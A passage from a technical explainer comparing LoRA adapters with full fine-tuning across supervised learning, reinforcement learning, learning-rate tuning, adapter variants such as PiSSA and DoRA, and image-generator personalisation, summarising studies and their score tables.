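Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, tested the capacity condition on writing clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, but ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so this was roughly 30 million tokens in total. Thinking Machines found the same pattern, with small adapters running out of capacity first.

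In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well adapters memorise facts. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, using lists of invented names and phone numbers that were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. Higher-rank adapters memorised more, and lower-rank adapters began to fail at shorter list lengths.

Those failures show that, under ordinary training settings, an adapter can start losing facts when it is still far from full by the estimate of 2 bits per trained number. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 20,000 tokens can carry at most 340,000 bits, and a phone list carries far fewer. Even a rank-2 adapter on only the query and value matrices would have about 850,000 trained numbers, which should hold 1.7 million bits.

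Back and colleagues also found that low ranks stored the most per trained number, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per number rose between rank 1 and rank 16. Back and colleagues measured how much an adapter could learn before its accuracy dropped below a threshold, while Tan and colleagues counted every stored bit after long training. A large adapter may be able to store more per number but still have more difficulty reaching that capacity in a short training run.

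The strongest evidence against adapters matching full fine-tuning comes from conversations that follow a procedure. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) drew flowcharts for booking travel, troubleshooting Zoom and handling insurance claims, then used a model to write thousands of conversations that followed them. They fine-tuned a different model on the conversations alone, so it had to learn the procedures without the flowcharts. A judge model scored its performance with simulated customers from 1 to 5.

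| Procedure | Steps in the flowchart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

(The scores are for carrying out the procedure correctly. The travel model has 3 billion parameters and the others have 8 billion.)

These adapters covered all the linear layers, so they met the first condition, and they probably met the second too. The smallest travel adapter, at rank 16, had 13 million trained parameters, or 26 million bits of capacity. To exceed that capacity, the 1,912 training conversations would have had to average more than 13,000 tokens each, but they lasted between 4 and 17 turns. The LoRA models almost always finished a conversation, but they skipped decisions or left out required information.

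On held-out travel conversations, rank-32 LoRA had a lower log loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89), so it would have ranked higher by the measure Thinking Machines used for its supervised experiments. But most tokens in a conversation are ordinary wording, and a model can predict them well and still go wrong at the few points where the procedure branches. Equal log loss is therefore only limited evidence of equal ability.

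Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to low rank itself, because rank 128 could capture at most 43–51% of the squared size of the changes that full fine-tuning made. As with the earlier measurements on code, this doesn't rule out a different low-rank solution that performs well. They also tried only one learning rate for LoRA. They argue that another rate wouldn't have helped because the loss had already reached its minimum, but it might have led to a different solution. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the rank-16 travel adapter scored 3.69 instead of 2.50, although full fine-tuning still scored higher on every procedure.

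### Why reinforcement learning needs so little

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. In reinforcement learning, which is widely used to train models to reason, a model writes its own answers and learns from a score instead of from example text.

It used a policy-gradient method on maths problems. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting the average reward for that problem gives the attempt's advantage. The update from one attempt is then

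G = S × advantage

where S is the change to the weights that would make the same attempt more likely. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others become less likely.

The model can compute S from its own text without knowing the right answer, so S carries no information about which attempts are correct. That information comes only from the advantage, a single number per attempt, whatever its length. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage provides at most about 1 bit per attempt, while a supervised example of several thousand tokens could provide several thousand bits.

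One of the runs made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Those 320,000 attempts provided at most about 320,000 bits of information to learn. A rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million trained parameters, enough to store 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

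These counts are upper limits. An attempt provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in ten succeeds, attempts provide just under half a bit on average, and if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. The argument applies only to methods that learn from a single score per attempt. A method that trained the model to predict what happens in its environment could get far more information from each attempt.

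The experiments supported the argument. On two sets of maths problems, Llama reached the same peak accuracy with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They then trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder problem set. With the best learning rate for each, LoRA at every rank tested and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically, and the models learned to check their work and backtrack.

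Hugging Face used the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 to repeat part of the Thinking Machines study. Over 500 steps of training on maths problems, the average reward followed the same curve with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues describe a case in which LoRA training substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. They also describe one in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with human preferences as the reward.

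The layer condition may be less strict for reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took four models already trained with reinforcement learning and, for each, trained a rank-32 adapter on the original base model to imitate the trained one. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, yet they matched the fully trained models' accuracy on two maths tests. An attention-only adapter can therefore hold the change that reinforcement learning makes. Learning that change from rewards is harder, and in Thinking Machines' experiments with reinforcement learning, attention-only adapters did worse than feed-forward ones.

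### Training 13 numbers

If reinforcement learning provides so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be much larger than necessary. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method designed to find out how small an adapter could be.

An ordinary LoRA can't shrink below rank 1, which still takes millions of numbers in a large model. TinyLoRA instead takes the two strongest pieces of each frozen matrix's singular value decomposition and learns how to recombine them:

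W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the directions and strengths of those two pieces. The P matrices are fixed, random 2×2 matrices. Training changes only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share the same multipliers, so a single number can adjust the whole model.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters and to 95% when they trained 120. Stored in 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and hold everything the model retained from tens of thousands of attempts.

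They also trained models on harder problems and averaged the scores over six maths tests.

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the instruction-tuned model, an adapter with 13 trainable parameters achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and one with 196 achieved 87%. The mathematics model achieved only about 80% of the improvement even with 100,352 parameters, so tiny adapters do not always match full fine-tuning.

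These numbers can't store much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Before adapter training, the instruction model scored 76% on the grade-school problems in one set of their experiments and 88.2% in another, where 13 trained numbers raised it only to 91.8%. Some of the larger gain from the 76% baseline may therefore have come from learning to answer in the form that the test expected.

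The adapter size needed also depends on the model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five parameters Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics and caution that the results may not carry over to science or creative writing.

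Supervised training did much worse at these sizes. On the same grade-school problems, it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues explain that supervised training gives every token of an example equal weight, including wording that has nothing to do with the answer. In reinforcement learning, features that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts. However, the model didn't write the supervised examples, and Morris and colleagues say that training it on its own outputs might change the comparison.

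Tan and colleagues found further evidence for this explanation when they trained the same adapter with supervised training and with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on adding three-digit numbers, the supervised version stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. They also hid random two-digit secrets in some of the answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the secret bits, and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for one. This makes reinforcement learning useful for someone who wants to share an adapter without revealing its training data, but a poor way to teach a model new facts.

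### Where parity failed in reinforcement learning

Several independent tests found differences that the bit count doesn't predict. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Averaged over six maths tests, full fine-tuning scored 44.9%, rank-32 LoRA 42.5% and rank-1 LoRA 40.5%, which was the same as the model's score before this training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum adapter size.

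A poor learning rate is at least as likely an explanation. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for every method, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one than full fine-tuning, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were even lower. The scores also didn't rise steadily with rank, since rank 16 beat rank 32 with 43.9%. Even so, a model that already writes long solutions can't gain much from a simple change of style, so it may need a larger adapter than the models in the 13-number experiments did.

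*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports that large adapters failed in an experiment using the same Qwen3 8B base model as Thinking Machines and the hardest 5,399 DeepMath problems. Ranks 1 to 32 scored between 76% and 79%, level with full fine-tuning at 77.3%. Rank 64 scored 73.1%, but rank 128 scored only 4.7% and rank 256 only 2.3%. A second run with a different random seed confirmed that rank 64 worked and rank 256 didn't.

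Extra capacity can't explain this collapse, so the cause must lie in the training process. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate and other settings for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning them separately might move the point of collapse. Thinking Machines did tune the learning rate and saw no collapse. Larger batches made the collapse worse in Kazakov and Javat's experiments. Rank 64 fell to 8.7% when the batch size doubled from 64 to 128, although this also halved the number of updates.

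Kazakov and Javat also trained the model on logic puzzles, where rank-8 LoRA solved 11.8% and full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. That gap is large for an adapter with 22 million trained parameters, which is far more than the bit count requires. But they ran each method only once on the puzzles, and full fine-tuning varied by several points between runs on the maths problems.

kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA*, a set of experiments with the training program prime-rl, reports similar differences between tasks. Rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning on sorting names alphabetically over several turns. When the model had to put shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 improved much more slowly than ranks 16 and 64, and the differences between ranks were even larger on long maths problems.

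Some of that may come from the size of the updates. These runs divided LoRA's output by √r instead of r. By Thinking Machines' reasoning, this makes the first change to the weights eight times larger at rank 64 than at rank 1. Rewards on the sentence task were still rising at rank 1 when training stopped after 100 steps, and kalomaze suspects that low ranks often need longer training to reach the same performance.

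## How much depends on tuning, and do newer adapter designs help?

Some of the failures described so far, such as those in the tests by Yin's team and by Kazakov and Javat, may have come from an untuned learning rate rather than from the adapter. Using the same rate for every method or rank favours whichever one that rate suits.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Learning Rate Matters*. They trained Llama-2-7B on maths problems with plain LoRA and with PiSSA, a redesign of LoRA that changes only the starting weights. These are some of their scores at rank 128, with all other settings the same.

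| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 29.2% | 33.4% |
| 0.00011 | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.0002 | 35.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.00036 | 35.1% | 27.9% |

PiSSA and LoRA are 0.1 points apart when each uses its best rate. A researcher who tried only the lowest of these rates would instead find PiSSA ahead by 4 points, or LoRA ahead by 7 if they tried only the highest.

Most published comparisons involve too little tuning of plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers that propose improvements to LoRA, and in 46 of them the researchers had tried fewer than three learning rates for the plain version. In their survey of the field, Li and colleagues focus on how the variants work and say little about their scores, because the models, datasets and tests differ too much for a fair comparison.

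### The factor of ten

LoRA's best learning rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tried a range of rates with both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models. The best-fitting ratio was 9.8, and it didn't depend on the width of the model. For runs of under about 100 steps, the company suggests a ratio closer to 15, though based on limited evidence.

Nobody has fully explained why LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tried to derive the ratio from two observations: LoRA's best rate hardly depends on rank, and LoRA at full rank should be comparable to full fine-tuning. Their reasoning gives a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and the company's usual α of 32, that is 64 rather than ten, and it would grow with the model's width.

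The higher ratio for short runs is easier to understand. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first. As B grows, updates to A at the same learning rate change the model's output more. A short run spends a larger share of its time in the slow early phase.

### Rank, α and starting values

The learning rate can't be judged separately from LoRA's other settings. Thinking Machines considers four of them: α, the learning rates η_A and η_B for the two matrices, and the typical size s of the random numbers in A at the start. With Adam, only two combinations of the four affect training:

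α × s × η_B

s / η_A

The first combination determines how far the earliest updates move the model. The second is roughly how many steps A takes to move well away from its starting values, since Adam changes each number by about the learning rate each step. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the default starting values of A lie between −1/64 and 1/64. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a number in A would take about 80 steps to move by 1/64.

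Doubling α while halving B's learning rate changes nothing. But most people use a single rate for both matrices, so halving it also slows A's training. Two studies that report the same learning rate may still have quite different updates if they used different values of α.

The effect of rank on the best learning rate also depends on the scaling factor. Thinking Machines used the original factor of α/r with α fixed, and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Many researchers instead raise α in proportion to r, which keeps the factor constant. When Lee and colleagues did this, rank 4 needed a learning rate 5.6 times as high as rank 256.

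A theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) accounts for both results. It predicts that the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank when the adapter's update is scaled by α/r. With a constant scaling factor, the best rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so going from rank 4 to 256 should reduce it by a factor of 8. Lee and colleagues found a factor of 5.6, which is as close to 8 as one could expect given that they tried only four rates for every factor of ten. Someone who raises the rank with a constant scaling factor and keeps the old learning rate may wrongly conclude that a larger adapter doesn't help.

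### What the redesigns change

**PiSSA.** Meng, Wang and Zhang proposed in 2024 that LoRA should start from the most important parts of the base matrix. PiSSA takes the singular value decomposition of W, puts the r strongest pieces into the product BA and freezes the rest:

W' = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

B₀ and A₀ are the starting values, so the two parts add up to W before training. These starting values are meant to help the adapter learn faster by letting it immediately adjust what the matrix does most strongly, instead of starting from random directions. Lee and colleagues report that PiSSA's original tests on Llama showed an improvement of around 10% on grade-school maths.

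**MiLoRA** instead trains the r weakest pieces and freezes the strong ones. This is meant to help the model learn a new task without disturbing what it already knows.

**DoRA.** A column of a weight matrix has a length and a direction. The column (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA trains the two separately:

W' = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

The division scales every column to length 1, and m holds one trainable length per column, which starts at the column's length in W. The low-rank update then has to learn only the directions. For a square matrix of width 4,096 at rank 16, m adds 4,096 parameters to LoRA's 131,072. Lee and colleagues cite a reported gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning.

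LoRA+, from Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, keeps the LoRA equation but gives B a higher learning rate than A. Chen and colleagues' theory suggests the two matrices might need different treatment because, with LoRA's usual starting values, updates to A contribute less and less as the rank grows and most of the learning happens in B. Thinking Machines notes that LoRA+ amounts to letting A change more slowly relative to its starting size, but could not improve on the default settings, which use the same rate for both.

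### What remains after tuning

Lee and colleagues compared nine variants of LoRA, including PiSSA, MiLoRA and DoRA but not LoRA+, with plain LoRA. The base models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The training sets covered maths (100,000 examples), code (104,000), commonsense questions (15,000) and general instructions (52,000). Learning rates ranged from 0.000002 to 0.02, ranks from 4 to 256 and batch sizes from 16 to 512, depending on the model and task. They tested all ten methods only on the smallest models.

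On maths with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, although some methods needed learning rates 18 times lower than LoRA's. For the larger models, the comparison covered LoRA and four redesigns at rank 128. The best and worst of these five differed by 0.43 points on maths and 1.75 on code for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and by up to 1.81 on maths for the 13-billion-parameter version.

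The small differences that remain depend partly on rank. These are the best maths scores for Llama-2-7B across the two batch sizes tried.

| Method | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 32.9% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| PiSSA | 31.9% | 34.3% | 35.8% |
| MiLoRA | 33.6% | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| DoRA | 33.6% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

DoRA is ahead throughout, but by at most 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues ran each Llama setting only once and took each method's best test score, which favours lucky runs. On Gemma, where they averaged three runs, DoRA's largest gains over LoRA were about 1 point, at rank 8. PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA on maths at low ranks and 0.33 ahead at rank 256. In the table, raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 128 adds 3 points, more than any redesign does.

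PiSSA trains the largest singular components of a weight matrix and MiLoRA trains the smallest, yet they perform almost equally well at rank 128. This makes it doubtful that either starting point much affects how well a model can eventually learn the task.

An adapter's starting point affects which learning rate works because it affects the curvature of the loss. In a model with a single weight w and loss λw²/2, the curvature is λ and the gradient is λw, so one update at learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. A rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step, while any rate above 2/λ moves w further from the minimum with each step. In a real model, the most sharply curved direction limits the rate. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature in Qwen's query matrices at the start of training. PiSSA's was about 10 times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. Curvature and learning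 rate matched less closely for two other redesigns, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed rates only 18 times lower.

A better design may still exist. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, which starts from the gradient of full fine-tuning. Its developers reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates. A redesign might also be worth using for reasons other than accuracy, such as less forgetting, but plain LoRA caused the least forgetting of the six designs that Li, Lu and Liu compared.

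### Tuning LoRA and full fine-tuning equally

*Learning Rate Matters* doesn't include full fine-tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful evidence for that comparison in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a 400-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads a text and assigns it a label, to judge whether prompts to a chatbot were safe. They began with preset learning rates in the usual ratio, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

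Over 15 runs each, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. Alderete and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the methods as equivalent if the difference was clearly under 2 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the test was inconclusive.

They then tried six learning rates for each method, with five runs per rate, and scored the results on separate validation data. LoRA reached 86.3–86.9% at rates between an eighth and a half of its preset, but only 83.6% at the preset and 68.0% at five times the preset. Full fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the learning rate. It scored between 85.9% and 86.8% at rates up to its preset, and still reached 83.2% at five times the preset.

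Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rates. The ratio of ten was therefore right, but both presets were too high, which hurt mainly LoRA. When Alderete and colleagues repeated the 15 runs at the selected rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which met their standard for equivalence. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

LoRA may not always be this sensitive to the learning rate. Alderete and colleagues multiplied the adapter's output by 16, while the Thinking Machines settings would multiply it by 2 at the same rank, and a larger multiplier makes a high learning rate riskier. In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning runs, LoRA had a wider range of good learning rates than full fine-tuning.

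This was also a classification task, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare at generating text. Alderete and colleagues did train a matching text-generating model to write its verdict, but only at the preset rates, where full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.65 points. LoRA caught up when the training examples also gave a one-sentence reason after each verdict. This raised its score by 4.0 points, more than switching to full fine-tuning did. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help.

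### Finding the rate with LoRA and using it for full fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues looked for a form of LoRA that would have the same best learning rate as full fine-tuning. Their theory simplifies Adam to a rule that moves every trained parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, η.

For a matrix with n inputs, one step of full fine-tuning at learning rate η changes each output by about ηn, because the n small weight changes all shift it in the same direction. The learning rate must therefore be proportional to 1/n to keep the outputs stable as models get wider.

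Now suppose LoRA instead starts with zeros in A and random numbers in B, with a constant scaling factor of 1. The first step changes each of the r numbers in Ax by about ηn. The entries of B have random signs and a typical size of 1/√r, so the r contributions to each output partly cancel, and the output also changes by about ηn. The best learning rate should therefore be proportional to 1/n at any rank, as in full fine-tuning.

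In experiments, the best learning rates for this reversed LoRA and for full fine-tuning matched on most models, including language models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter one trained by reinforcement learning. The exception was RoBERTa-large, where full fine-tuning worked best at a slightly lower rate. The theory assumes very wide models and only one trainable layer. Matching proportions are necessary for the rates to agree, but not sufficient.

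The theory doesn't explain why LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning either. For ordinary LoRA, it predicts a best rate proportional to 1/√n, where n is the model's width, so this ratio should double when a model becomes four times as wide. Thinking Machines found no such trend across the 14 models it tested.

### Method or tuning?

Most of the reported advantage of newer adapter designs over plain LoRA seems to come from tuning. When each method's learning rate is tuned separately, gains of 10% or more shrink to 1 or 2 points, and sometimes disappear.

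Tuning removed the entire gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the prompt-safety test, but not in experiments by Qu, Huang and Horvath (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). They trained Llama-2-7B with Adam, searched for the best learning rate for each method and task, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Task | LoRA, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 67.4% | 67.5% |
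| Maths | 59.6% | 61.7% |
| Code | 27.9% | 35.6% |

The low rank probably explains at least part of the gap of nearly 8 points on code, since Biderman and colleagues needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning on code instructions. The learning rate can't easily explain a gap of that size. The choice of optimiser also matters. With Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, LoRA scored 59.6% on maths, compared with 57.4% for full fine-tuning.

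A gap of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better if the methods were trained with the same learning rate or with untested presets. Larger gaps that remain after a hyperparameter search, as they do on code, are more likely to reflect a limit of the adapter.

Searching for a good learning rate can use up the computing time that LoRA saves. A LoRA run needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of a full fine-tuning run, so trying six rates takes about as much as four full runs. Anyone who could have fully fine-tuned once at a rate already known to work therefore saves no computing time. Alderete and colleagues' search took 60 runs, but most people can stop much sooner because they need a good model rather than a precise comparison. The savings in memory and storage remain, because the trials can run one after another and only the best adapter has to be kept.

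The search can also be much smaller. Lee and colleagues advise fixing a small or medium batch size and tuning only the learning rate. They found that the best learning rate fell by a factor of only 3.1 when the training set grew from 5,000 examples to 395,000, so trials on a sample of the data give a useful first estimate of it. Four trials on a tenth of the data, followed by one complete LoRA run, would take about 93% of the arithmetic of a single full fine-tuning run.

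## What can adapters teach an image or video generator?

The comparisons so far come almost entirely from language models, which had thousands or millions of examples to learn from. Someone adapting an image generator may have five photographs of a pet or a product. Personalisation means teaching a generator a particular subject or style from a few such examples, and LoRA is a popular way to do it. According to the *2024 Transparency Report* from Civitai, a site where people share image and video generators, users trained about 446,000 LoRA adapters there that year. Training brought in about $300,000, or about 67 cents per adapter. The adapter count covers every purpose, including misuse, and leaves out adapters that people trained on their own computers.

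### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In training, the program compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z₀, and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The step t determines how much noise goes in. The network receives z_t, t and the picture's caption, and predicts the noise ε. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. Suppose α_t is 0.8, σ_t is 0.6, one entry of the grid is 1 and its noise is 0.5. The mixture is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.8 recovers the original 1. When a picture is nearly all noise, the prediction can only be rough, so the generator removes a little noise at a time, often over about 50 steps. A decoder then turns the finished grid into an image.

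The prompt guides every step through cross-attention. This works like attention in a language model, except that the queries come from regions of the image and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. The attention scores measure how relevant each word is to each region, as *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) explains, so a patch that is turning into a dog's ear can draw on the word "dog".

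In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, the denoising network has 16 layers with both cross-attention and self-attention, which compares regions of the image with one another. LoRA usually adapts the attention matrices, and sometimes the feed-forward ones too. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a newer open-weight family, use transformers for denoising. LoRA adapts these in the same way, using the same equation as in a language model.

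### Four ways to teach a subject

**Textual inversion** adds one new word to a generator's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) froze a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and trained the embedding on three to five pictures of a subject. The new word, S, then works in ordinary prompts such as "an oil painting of S". The method is close to prompt tuning with a one-token prompt, and the trained embedding takes up a few kilobytes. The method can also learn a drawing style. Using two or three new words didn't improve likeness much and made the subject harder to place in new scenes.

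**DreamBooth** originally trained all the weights of the image network. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, also used three to five pictures, and captioned each one with a rare token and an ordinary noun, as in "a V dog". The noun lets the model use what it already knows about dogs. When the researchers captioned a backpack as a "can", the model sometimes drew cylindrical backpacks. To stop every dog from turning into the new one, they had the original model generate pictures of "a dog" and added these to the training:

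loss = error on the subject's pictures + λ × error on the generated pictures

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the model's general idea of a dog. People now call this recipe DreamBooth whether they train all the weights or only an adapter.

**Custom Diffusion** trains a small part of the existing network. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned every weight and found that the cross-attention layers changed much more than the rest, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Text enters these layers only through the key and value matrices, so Custom Diffusion trains just those and a word embedding. It isn't strictly an adapter, because it changes existing weights instead of adding new ones, but it also saves storage because only the trained weights need to be kept.

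LoRA can be combined with textual inversion. *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this on a 7-billion-parameter generator that produces images token by token. The new word's embedding is trained first and the LoRA matrices afterwards.

| Method | What training changes | Pictures | Saved per subject | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
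| Textual inversion | One word embedding | 3–5 | A few kilobytes | About 2 hours on two V100s |
| DreamBooth, original form | All weights of the image network | 3–5 | 3 GB | 5 minutes on one A100 |
| Custom Diffusion | Key and value matrices in cross-attention, and a word embedding | 4 or more | 75 MB | 6 minutes on two A100s |
| LoRA (Sun and colleagues) | Two thin matrices for each adapted matrix, and a word embedding | 4–6 | 25 MB at rank 16 | 15 minutes for the word, then 100–170 steps on one H100 |

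Training times depend heavily on the software and settings. When Kumari and colleagues ran another group's version of DreamBooth, it took about an hour on four A100s, nearly 50 times as much chip time as Ruiz and colleagues reported. LoRA wasn't the quickest to train. Sun and colleagues trained the full matrices in only about 70 steps, or two minutes.

Memory is less of an obstacle to training adapters for these generators than for large language models. In *CARE-LoRA* (2026), ordinary rank-8 LoRA training on the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 peaked at about 10 GB, which many consumer graphics cards have. A variant that compresses the stored activations cut this by 13% with almost the same results.

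### Measuring likeness and prompt agreement

A personalised image should look like the subject and match the prompt. Researchers usually measure both with cosine similarity between lists of numbers that other neural networks produce.

- **CLIP-I** compares generated images with real pictures of the subject, using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It can miss the difference between two yellow clocks, because the same caption would fit both.
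- **DINO** makes the same comparison with a network that learned from images without labels and is better at telling individuals apart. Ruiz and colleagues prefer it for this reason.
- **CLIP-T** compares each generated image with its prompt.

Real photographs of the same subject score 0.774 on DINO and 0.885 on CLIP-I when compared with one another, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic target. With Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scored 0.668 on DINO and 0.305 on CLIP-T, while textual inversion scored 0.569 and 0.255. People also preferred DreamBooth to textual inversion, by 68% to 22% for likeness and 81% to 12% for prompt agreement.

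A high likeness score can mislead on its own, because a model that copied its training pictures and ignored the prompt would score very well. In Kumari and colleagues' tests, textual inversion had the highest CLIP likeness of any method (0.827, against 0.776 for DreamBooth) but by far the worst prompt agreement.

### LoRA against fuller fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tested 30 subjects with 25 prompts each. These are some of their results.

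| What they trained | Trained numbers | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word only | 4,096 | 0.601 | 0.754 | 0.320 |
| LoRA, rank 16, every fourth layer | 3.2 million | 0.630 | 0.769 | 0.319 |
| LoRA, rank 16, every layer | 12.6 million | 0.657 | 0.781 | 0.316 |
| LoRA, rank 256, every fourth layer | 50.4 million | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.317 |
| LoRA, rank 256, every layer | 201.4 million | 0.668 | 0.785 | 0.312 |
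| Full fine-tuning | 1.61 billion | 0.671 | 0.785 | 0.314 |

Full fine-tuning scored slightly higher on likeness. Ruiz and colleagues' user study suggests that people notice a DINO gap of about 0.1, and even rank-16 LoRA was only 0.014 behind. Adapting every layer helped more than raising the rank, much as it does in language models. The "full" fine-tuning also trained less than a quarter of the model, since its 1.61 billion parameters are exactly the number of entries in the query, key and value matrices of all 32 layers.

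On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning of the transformer blocks. *Diffu-LoRA* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports scores for 12 subjects, including a teapot, a clock and several dogs. LoRA on all six linear layers of each block averaged 0.457 on DINO, 0.748 on CLIP-I and 0.248 on CLIP-T, compared with 0.428, 0.724 and 0.242 for full fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which starts with extra rank everywhere and removes the least useful pieces during training, scored higher still, at 0.477, 0.760 and 0.260.

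These results don't establish that LoRA is better than full fine-tuning. Li and Zhu appear to have used the same learning rate for every method, a hundred times the rate that Ruiz and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so this probably handicapped full fine-tuning. Scores also vary too much between studies to compare directly. Ordinary LoRA averaged 0.432 on DINO in *CARE-LoRA* and over 0.65 in Sun and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different base models and subjects.

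Other comparisons suggest that LoRA learns a subject less thoroughly. *Anchor to Expand* (2025) found that DreamBooth with LoRA followed prompts well partly because it had underfitted the subject. DreamBooth without LoRA kept the subject's appearance but sometimes stayed so close to the reference pictures that it ignored the prompt. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) likewise shows cases where the LoRA version lost some of the subject's recognisable features. Similarly, LoRA tends to learn less and forget less in language models.

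### Copying and bleeding

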